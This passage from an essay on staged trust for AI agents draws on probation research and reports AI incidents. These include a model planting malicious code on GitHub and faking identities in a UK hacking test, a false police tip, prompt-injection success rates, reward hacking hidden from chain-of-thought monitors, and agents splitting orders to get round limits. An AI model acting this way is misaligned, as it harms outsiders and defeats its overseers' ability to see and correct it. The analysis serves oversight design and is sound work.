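The overall differences in arrests, convictions and revocations could all be due to chance. For arrests, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 1. HOPE may therefore have helped a little, but any benefit was far smaller than the first results in Hawaii had suggested.

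HOPE did get people to follow some rules better. They missed fewer visits, and more of them paid their fees. They took about 27,000 drug tests, compared with 5,000 in the other group, yet had only a little over twice as many drug-related violations. According to CrimeSolutions, HOPE probationers were also less likely to fail the researchers' own drug tests after a year, although only 149 people took part. But better compliance didn't lead to less crime. Some probationers told interviewers they were going along with the programme until it ended and would then return to their old lives.

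### Whether the trial was fair

The Marron Institute, part of Hawken's university, argues that the trial tested one rigid version of the idea. The four counties used no rewards and jailed people for more than ten days per violation on average, while Hawaii now uses two days for most violations. Some counties jailed people for unpaid fees, which Hawaii never did. Probationers can have as many as sixty rules to remember. The evaluation also began on the first day, before anyone had reason to believe the judge's warnings, and later entrants did better than the first ones.

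Some of this is persuasive. The median jail stay was only four days, but the mean works out at about 12, so a minority of people must have had much longer stays. The institute also complained that the first published results left out drug use. The 2018 report includes it, and the improvement in drug use is the best argument for the programme. In *Still HOPEful* (2020), Keith Humphreys and Beau Kilmer also question whether the replication failed, and treat the approach as a way to reduce substance use.

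Alm's own objection is that he meant the sanctions to support a probation service that already worked on people's problems. At least two of the four counties had a service partly like that, but the researchers didn't measure how well it worked alongside HOPE. A separate randomised trial of a similar programme in Delaware found no reduction in drug use or crime. The idea may still suit some people, but it isn't reliable, because it didn't reduce crime even in four counties with extra money and regular coaching.

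An agent with no memory of its last task learns no more from a quick punishment than from a slow one. Speed still matters because it limits what the agent can do before somebody stops it. A program can take away an agent's email account in a second, whereas the four counties managed to hold a hearing within three days for only 37 to 66 percent of violations.

### Prison for breaking the rules

About 3.8 million people were on probation or parole in the United States at the end of 2023, according to the R Street Institute's *Boulders on the Hill*. A person on probation usually has a suspended prison sentence, which revocation can bring into force. In North Carolina, that sentence is typically one to five months for a minor offence and several months to two years for a felony. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Safely Cut Incarceration, States Rethink Responses to Supervision Violations* (2019)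 reports that probation revocations accounted for more than half of the state's new prison admissions in the 2009 financial year. More than three-quarters of those revocations were for technical violations, meaning rule-breaking without a new conviction. Technical violations therefore accounted for over a third of all new admissions.

In 2011 the state largely stopped imprisoning people for technical breaches of probation, such as unpaid fees and drug use. Rose (2021), in *Who Gets a Second Chance?*, used the change to find out what those people would have done if they had stayed free. He compared them with people on unsupervised probation, where nobody enforced the technical rules and the reform changed nothing. In the first year of probation, technical revocations fell by 5.3 percentage points, from 15 percent, and arrests rose by 2.0 points.

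Rose concludes that about 37 of every 100 people whom the reform spared from prison were arrested within that first year. This was about ten percentage points above the average for probationers, so breaking a rule was a weak sign of higher risk. To prevent those 37 people from being arrested, the state would also have had to imprison 63 people whom the police would not have arrested that year. Revocation for breaking these rules also missed about 94 percent of the people who would reoffend in the first year.

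The threat of prison seems to have done little to deter crime, since people behaved much the same after a state reform weakened it. For every $100 the state spent on revoking probation, it saved about $35 on imprisoning the same people for new crimes. Revocation was worthwhile only if preventing an arrest was worth at least about $40,000 to society. The reform also closed a large gap between black and other probationers. Among the people it spared from prison, police arrested 31 percent of black probationers and 56 percent of other probationers, so the old rules had been sending many low-risk black people to prison.

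Failing to pay fees predicted crime particularly poorly, less well than drug use or missed appointments did. Rose estimates that if the state stopped revoking probation for unpaid fees, violations of the remaining rules would predict reoffending more accurately.

A firm can check its own rules in the same way. North Carolina had to wait for a reform to learn what imprisoned people would have done if they had stayed free, but a firm can replay a task in the sandbox with the block removed and see what the agent does next. If breaches of a rule never lead to anything worse, the firm can drop the rule or stop treating breaches as a warning.

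A small breach may not be trivial. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. The rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, and the experiment tested the effects of training, so it doesn't show what one breach reveals about a model that is no longer being trained. Still, the result is a reason to worry more about an agent that cheats or works around a control than about one that misreads an instruction.

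### Sorting what happened

The firm can sort serious incidents and rule-breaking by asking what would have happened if no safeguard had been in the way.

| Kind of event | Example | Straight away | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The agent emails the firm's prices to a competitor | Pause the agent and withdraw the power it misused from every copy | Repair the cause, test again and restart the record |
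| Near miss | It tries to change a supplier's bank details, and the payment system refuses | Block the action and demote the agent | Repair the cause and test again |
| Harmless breach | It leaves the date off a report | Let it carry on | Count the breaches, and correct the instruction if they continue |

A near miss deserves nearly the same response as actual harm, because the agent did what would have caused the loss and only a safeguard prevented it. People can easily mistake a near miss for a harmless breach. OpenAI's staff let a test run continue after an alert in June 2026, two weeks before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

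Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong toner order that costs £15 to return, need a separate rule based on how often they happen. If the firm demoted the agent after each one, the agent would hardly ever leave stage 2.

### Choosing a response

Blocking stops one action, which may be enough if the firm already understands the fault. But the agent may look for another way to do the same thing, as Mythos 5 often did in Anthropic's replays, so the firm should pause the agent after several blocks in a row.

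A pause stops all the agent's work while someone finds out what happened. It suits cases where nobody yet knows how far the damage has spread. Staff should save the agent's logs, its notes and copies of the pages it read, because a hostile web page may be changed to look harmless by the next day.

Demotion lets the agent keep doing the work it can still do safely. It should last until the firm has fixed the cause and tested the fix, rather than ending on a set date like a stay in jail.

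Most repairs change the agent's tools, instructions or access. Retraining changes the model itself, so most of the agent's record no longer applies. The supplies firm probably can't retrain the model, but it can report the fault to the developer or switch to another model.

Suppose the agent is at stage 3, buying paper and toner on its own. One night it receives a forged email claiming that the supplier has a new bank account, and it tries to change the account details. The payment system blocks the change, and the agent automatically drops to stage 2. In the morning an employee finds the email in the log and replays the task 20 times in the sandbox. The agent tries to change the details in 7 of the replays. The employee adds an instruction never to act on such requests, and in 20 more replays the agent never tries to change the details.

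The instruction clearly helps, but 20 clean replays can't rule out a failure rate of about 14 percent. So the firm should also have its email system send any message about bank details to a person before the agent can read it. The firm can then test the repair with forged emails that the employee didn't use when writing the instruction.

### Automatic demotion

A person should authorise each promotion, but a program can demote an agent without waiting for anyone's consent, mainly because an unnecessary demotion costs much less than a serious fault could. While the agent is buying only paper and toner, it places about five orders a week, and approving each one costs £1, so an unnecessary four-week demotion wastes £20. An agent that has gone badly wrong could waste its whole £200 limit every week, or £800 over the same period. Demotion is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 2.5 percent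 chance that the agent has such a fault.

An agent's single attempt to pay a fraudster is much stronger evidence of whether it can be trusted than a single correct order. People also have reasons to delay demoting the agent, especially if they need its work soon.

Automatic demotion has its own risks. If the agent has just cancelled one paper order to place a better one, losing its access before it places the second could leave the firm with no paper. The program should therefore stop the agent from starting anything new and give a person a list of its unfinished tasks. Outsiders might also trigger demotions on purpose. If every forged email sent the agent back to stage 2, someone could keep it there by sending one email a week. It's better to demote the agent for what it tries to do than for what somebody sends it.

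For ordinary mistakes, the rule also has to keep the agent from moving back and forth between stages by chance. Suppose the agent now buys everything at stage 3, places 25 orders a week and gets 4 percent of them wrong. The firm checks each batch of 50 orders, catches every mistake, demotes the agent if three or more are wrong and promotes it again if two or fewer are. Even if the agent's error rate stays the same, about a third of its batches will contain three or more mistakes, so it will move up or down about 11 times a year.

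The solution is to leave a gap between the two thresholds. If the firm demotes the agent at six mistakes and considers promoting it only after a batch with at most one, the same agent will change stage less than once a year. With the wider gap, the firm will take slightly longer to detect a real decline. If the agent's error rate rose to 15 percent, it would have about a 78 percent chance of reaching six mistakes in the next batch.

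A second demotion for the same fault means that the firm hasn't fixed the cause, and somebody other than the person who made the first fix should look for it. AI developers have this problem too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for repeatedly exposing its models' written reasoning to the scoring system in training.

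### Holding back every copy

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of an agent, each doing 50 tasks a week, and they commit one serious failure in every 10,000 tasks, or about one a week. If the company demotes only the copy that failed, the other 199 still have the same fault. If it did this after every failure, it would still have about 46 serious failures in a year, compared with 52 if it did nothing.

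The company should treat a serious failure by one copy as a failure by all of them, at least until it knows the cause. If the cause is a faulty tool, the company can restore access for copies that don't use it, but should also check agents that run on other models and use the same tool. If the cause is the model's poor judgement, as it was with Mythos 5, the fault may appear in any job that gives the model similar powers.

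Stopping 200 agents because of one email could be very expensive, and managers will be tempted to make exceptions. It's usually enough to withdraw the permission involved. After a leaked email, all 200 copies could keep reading and drafting, but a person would have to approve each message before it was sent.

The supplies firm has only one copy of the agent, but thousands of other customers may be using the same model. If the developer announces that the model has leaked somebody's data, the firm should treat this as evidence about its own agent and replay the case on it, even if the firm's log shows no violations.

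### Penalties that hide the behaviour

Retraining can make a fault harder to see without removing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, the model used 61 percent less language about shortcuts, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions had risen by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

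Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The penalty probably caused this apparent improvement. In a comparable run where the scoring couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, according to passages quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the result as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

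Other evidence is mixed. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that models penalised for their reasoning could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally scored the reasoning of several released models during training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported no clear sign that this had made the models less open. Redwood Research reviewed that analysis and said the evidence rules out a huge effect, but that OpenAI's methods were weak enough that they could have missed a serious one.

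Differences between the models might also explain why only Google saw a clear effect. OpenAI has found that several leading models have little control over what they write in their reasoning, which should make it harder for them to hide anything there. Cheng notes that Google's models have more of this control than OpenAI's. However, the two companies' training also differed in other ways.

Google's result resembles the rise in absconding among closely supervised men in Philadelphia, since in both cases pressure reduced what the supervisors could see. But a man who absconds decides to leave, and his officer notices when he misses appointments. Google's model could have stopped mentioning shortcuts without any intent to hide them, because training favoured reasoning that left them out, and its record looked better as the problem grew. Police can also find an absconder and bring him back, while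 a developer may struggle to restore candid reasoning. Redwood Research warns that if a developer uses such a model to start training the next one, the next one may partly inherit the tendency to leave out shortcuts.

Demotion doesn't have this effect on an agent if nobody trains the model on the result. But a firm can hide a fault without training. If it tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms, it may have chosen the version whose faults the monitor is worst at detecting. An employee who loses a useful assistant for a month after reporting a near miss may also not report the next one. The log should therefore record near misses automatically, and the firm shouldn't blame the person who reports one.

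The firm also needs a test that nobody uses to train the agent or choose its instructions. For example, it could ask the agent in the sandbox to buy a £400 chair when the limit is £300 an order, and count, from the orders alone, how often the agent splits the purchase to get around the limit. If the agent splits as many orders as it did in the spring but mentions such tricks half as often in its reasoning, its behaviour hasn't improved and it has become less open.

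## Opening the whole internet

At stage 5 the firm still has its spending limits and monitor. But it no longer chooses whom the supplies agent deals with, and it can't fix most of the agent's mistakes by returning a purchase.

### Text that strangers write

Suppose the agent is comparing paper weights and opens a page whose last line tells AI assistants to end their reply with a poem about geese. A person would ignore the line, but an agent may well add the poem, because a language model receives the firm's request and the page as one run of text and has to work out which parts are instructions. This is a harmless example of prompt injection. An attacker can use the same method to try to get the firm's prices, and can hide the instruction from people by putting it in white text on a white background.

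Developers train models to ignore such text, scan pages for it and limit what an agent can do after reading it. The success rate of an attack still depends heavily on where the agent is working. In tests reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), no attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6 percent of scenarios, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards.

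Opus 4.6 is several versions old, and newer models resist attacks much better. In the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code, for example, attacks almost never succeeded. But a low success rate is less reassuring on the open web, because an attacker can publish one page and wait for thousands of agents to read it.

The supplies agent requests about 600 pages a week, or 31,000 a year. Suppose 1 page in 10,000 carries instructions aimed at shopping agents, and 1 percent of those instructions work. The firm would suffer a successful attack about once every 32 years. If 10,000 firms used the same agent, together they would suffer about 310 a year, and the attackers would soon learn which wording works. The developer therefore has to worry about a risk that any one customer could reasonably ignore.

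### People who never agreed to take part

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description.

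The site had marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. If one had, Anthropic could have withdrawn the tip but could not have given back the time spent on it or undone the effect on the victim's family. The police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later, a delay they called unacceptable.

The model had been careless but had not broken a stated rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. According to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026), Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, none of which the department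 processed.

A list of forbidden actions is bound to have gaps on the open internet, where nobody can foresee every kind of web form. The firm would do better to list the few things the agent may send, such as an order at a shop's checkout, and have software block anything else it tries to send.

### An open connection on purpose

Anthropic's own hacking tests were connected to the internet by mistake, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately left its connection open when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project that July. The institute wanted to know what the models could do at their most dangerous, so it let them download tools from the internet, as a human attacker could, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Both choices were common practice, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

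In one exercise, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models, agents tried to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), it then noticed that a machine in the exercise contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and decided to plant malicious code there for the machine to download. The code it tried to change belonged to people outside the exercise. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and a second invented person vouched for it.

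The maintainer refused the change, and an outside developer who suspected the code tested it safely and warned the project. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant; those people were strangers who had not volunteered to be a safeguard.

The faulty instructions explain only part of this, since in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the institute had not thought that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

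Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21 percent of its 43 runs. That is not a reliable estimate of how often it misbehaves, because the runs weren't independent and the setting was extreme. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute has no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

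Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of the year's incidents. That is slightly harsh on the institute, whose general security monitoring did detect unusual data leaving a test machine, after which staff stopped every run within an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on Saturday, July 25, and the alert came on Tuesday morning. A monitor built for the exercise might have stopped them on the first day.

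### When a warning works

Järviniemi and colleagues tested in simulation whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if somebody had made clear that its target was a real person. They replayed the worst run from the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically write themselves a summary of the work so far, and the researchers added notes to this summary saying that the maintainer was a real human, unconnected with the exercise, on the real internet.

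The notes made no difference to the attack rate. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with 16 notes. With about four notes, it would usually say, if asked, that an attack would do real harm. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Bot Mutiny reports a more hopeful result from Anthropic's own replays. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started early in the run. The figure fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. But when replays started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped by itself in only 2 percent of them, and in 5 percent when the record made clear that it was dealing with real developers.

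The two sets of results are consistent if a warning works mainly before the model has committed to a plan. Anthropic suggests a similar explanation, which it calls momentum. Timing may not be the whole explanation, because the notes also differed in wording and position, and a note in a summary probably has less authority than an instruction from the operator. But the possible effect of timing is a good reason to state the limits when a task begins and to have the monitor block the first step out of bounds, since telling the agent at the fifth step that it is hurting someone may achieve nothing.

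### Ways to open the web

A company can open the web to its agents gradually in several ways, each of which limits a different kind of damage:

| Opening by | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | How many people one fault can hurt | Each user, and anyone the agent meets, faces the full risk |
| Type of site | Which strangers the agent can affect | Hostile text on the permitted sites |
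| Spending limit | Losses from bad purchases | Leaks, false statements and harm to outsiders |
| Time | How long a fault can continue before somebody looks | Anything that does its damage in a minute |

Anthropic combined several of these when it launched its browser agent, which reads and clicks on web pages for the user. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers to the company's most expensive individual plan. The agent could not visit some types of site, such as financial services, and needed approval before it published, bought or shared personal data. In tests before the launch, prompt injections succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them.

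In November 2025 Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on that plan, and in December to all paying subscribers. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), published with the November expansion, reported an attack success rate of about 1 percent for a newer model facing a more adaptive attacker. The company said this was still a meaningful risk.

Reporting a figure at each step was good practice, and more companies should do it. But Anthropic had justified the trial by saying that internal tests can't reproduce how people really browse, and the figure it gave for the next step came from another internal test. A count of failures among the first 1,000 users would have been better evidence. If each user had given the agent 20 tasks a week, and someone had looked properly for failures, one week without any could have put the failure rate below 0.015 percent.

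OpenAI released its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers on its higher-priced plans in September 2026 and to those paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. OpenAI does not seem to have published what it learned in the three months between the two releases, so outsiders can't tell whether it staggered them as a test or just as a sales plan.

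Opening the internet first to users who pay more has two weaknesses as a test. These users are not a random sample, and may be more experienced or have more to lose. Attackers may also ignore an agent with a thousand users and start writing pages to mislead it when it has ten million. A trial can give a fairly good estimate of how often the agent makes its own mistakes, but not of how often strangers will succeed in misleading it later.

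The British incident illustrates a weakness in opening access by type of site. The institute wanted its agents to download tools, but a site that offers them, like GitHub, also lets visitors open accounts, submit code and write to people. An allowlist that included GitHub would have permitted the attack. A rule that let agents fetch files but not submit anything would have suited that purpose much better, although even a request for a page can leak data.

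For the supplies firm, limits on time and money are the easiest to combine. It could open stage 5 on weekday mornings, when an employee can respond to an alarm, and give the agent a card holding £50. The agent would go back to stage 4 in the afternoon.

The developers have since become more cautious in their own tests. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic notes that internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests in July and no longer is. The institute now requires a reason for granting it. Both now make access conditional instead of granting it by default, which is a sounder basis for opening the web than a date or a price.

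### The place of release

Most people who leave prison go back to the area they came from. After Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana in 2005, many could not because the storm had destroyed their neighbourhoods. Kirk (2009), in *A Natural Experiment on Residential Change and Recidivism*, used this to test whether moving to a different area affects reoffending. Parolees who choose to move may be more determined to change, but the hurricane also displaced people who would otherwise have gone home.

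Kirk estimated that moving to a different parish, Louisiana's equivalent of a county, cut the chance of returning to prison within a year by about 15 percentage points. In *Residential Change as a Turning Point in the Life Course of Crime* (2012), he followed former prisoners from New Orleans for three years and found that those who had moved were still less likely to have returned to prison.

This effect is unusually large for something that did not involve changing the person. But the estimate comes from a disaster that disrupted policing, housing and jobs as well as where people lived. Returns to prison also depend partly on officials, and parole offices may differ in how readily they send people back. *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism* (2018) describes a later randomised pilot in Maryland, in which Kirk and colleagues offered people housing away from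 home, but the pilot was too small to settle the question.

Kirk also used the hurricane to study what happens when many former prisoners live close together. *A natural experiment of the consequences of concentrating former prisoners in the same neighborhoods* (2015) found that this raised the rate at which they returned to prison. That is consistent with the worse results of Iowa's larger halfway houses, though neither finding shows exactly how neighbours affect one another.

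The mechanism may not carry over to agents, which have no old friends to avoid. But the evidence that surroundings matter is at least as strong for agents as for people. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment and often gave in to them in another. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined why it held back when it did:

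| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

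GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because something blocked it, such as a site that wouldn't let it open an account. With fewer obstacles, its score might be much worse. These reasons come from the models' own written reasoning, which may not be reliable, and GPT-6 Astra said in 89 percent of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated. Still, a firm that looked only at the scores could not tell which of its agents depended on outside obstacles to hold them back.

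The place of release therefore deserves at least as much design work as the agent, and for most firms it deserves more. The supplies firm can't retrain the model, but it can choose which sites the agent buys from. It could start stage 5 on marketplaces that hold the buyer's money until the goods arrive, pay with a card whose issuer refunds fraudulent charges, and avoid sites where buyers can post public messages. Mistakes there are more likely to stay small and reversible. Parole boards have fewer choices, because a person has a family and a right to live somewhere, and moving someone away from bad company may also take them away from the people who help them.

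The firm can't design the whole internet, though. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code was protecting a part of the internet that the institute had never thought about.

### Who should decide

The purchasing manager can reasonably decide alone to promote the agent to stage 3, because the firm bears nearly all the losses if the decision is wrong. At stage 5, outsiders who have no say in the decision bear some of the losses, and the manager benefits from the agent's work. Someone else in the firm should therefore have to approve the move to stage 5, preferably whoever would have to answer an outsider's complaint.

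AI developers have the same conflict on a larger scale. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models first to selected partners and slowed or paused some releases and training, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Dots compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from a startup. A company that holds back its agent for six months while a rival doesn't may lose customers without making the internet any safer. The desire for a usable product creates the same pressure inside a company. Anthropic, for example, released the more usable of its two versions of Mythos 5.

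Outside evaluators can counter this if they see enough. According to Anthropic, METR first investigated the company's four incidents under an agreement, initially for eight weeks, that gave it the transcripts and let staff share confidential information. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, comparing them to the examiners who work inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

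The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power under these arrangements. A bank's supervisor can order the bank to change what it does, but the announced terms cover what evaluators may see and publish, and give them no power to stop a release. That makes an evaluator more like a psychologist who writes a report for a parole board than like the board itself. Redactions can also matter. When METR assessed how fast research was accelerating at Anthropic, the company removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

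Giving evaluators the final decision would also have problems. Delays don't hurt them, so they may be too cautious, and independence doesn't guarantee good judgement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside evaluator with no product to sell, gave Mythos 5 internet access. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It then asked METR to review what had happened, and other evaluators probably need outside review as well.

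A reasonable division would let the developer propose a promotion and let an outside body delay it for a fixed period, with published reasons. A limited delay is less burdensome than a permanent refusal, and the developer would have to answer the objection in public. Nobody seems to have tried this with agents. Governments have so far concentrated on what happens after an incident. American officials said in October that AI companies must notify the people affected by incidents and fix the cause, according to Stan.

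Holding back a useful agent also has a cost. If the supplies agent makes five purchases a month from unfamiliar sellers and each takes an employee ten minutes to approve, staying at stage 4 costs the firm about £200 a year. If the worst likely mistake is a £20,000 contract that the firm can't cancel, opening stage 5 would save money only if it added less than a 1 percent chance of such a mistake each year. The cost of staying at stage 4 would be much higher for an agent that deals only with new suppliers.

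The firm could never show by itself that the chance is below 1 percent, because it would need 300 years without such a mistake, by the rule of three. A developer with 10,000 similar agents already at stage 5 would accumulate that many agent-years in 11 days. The agents share a model, so their failures would not be independent, and the developer would need more than 11 days to see what new attacks appear. But the developer could learn far more in a few months than any customer could in a lifetime, provided customers report their failures and the developer publishes the count.

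The developer should open the whole internet first to customers whose agents hold few secrets, spend little and buy from sellers who accept returns, rather than to the customers who pay the most.
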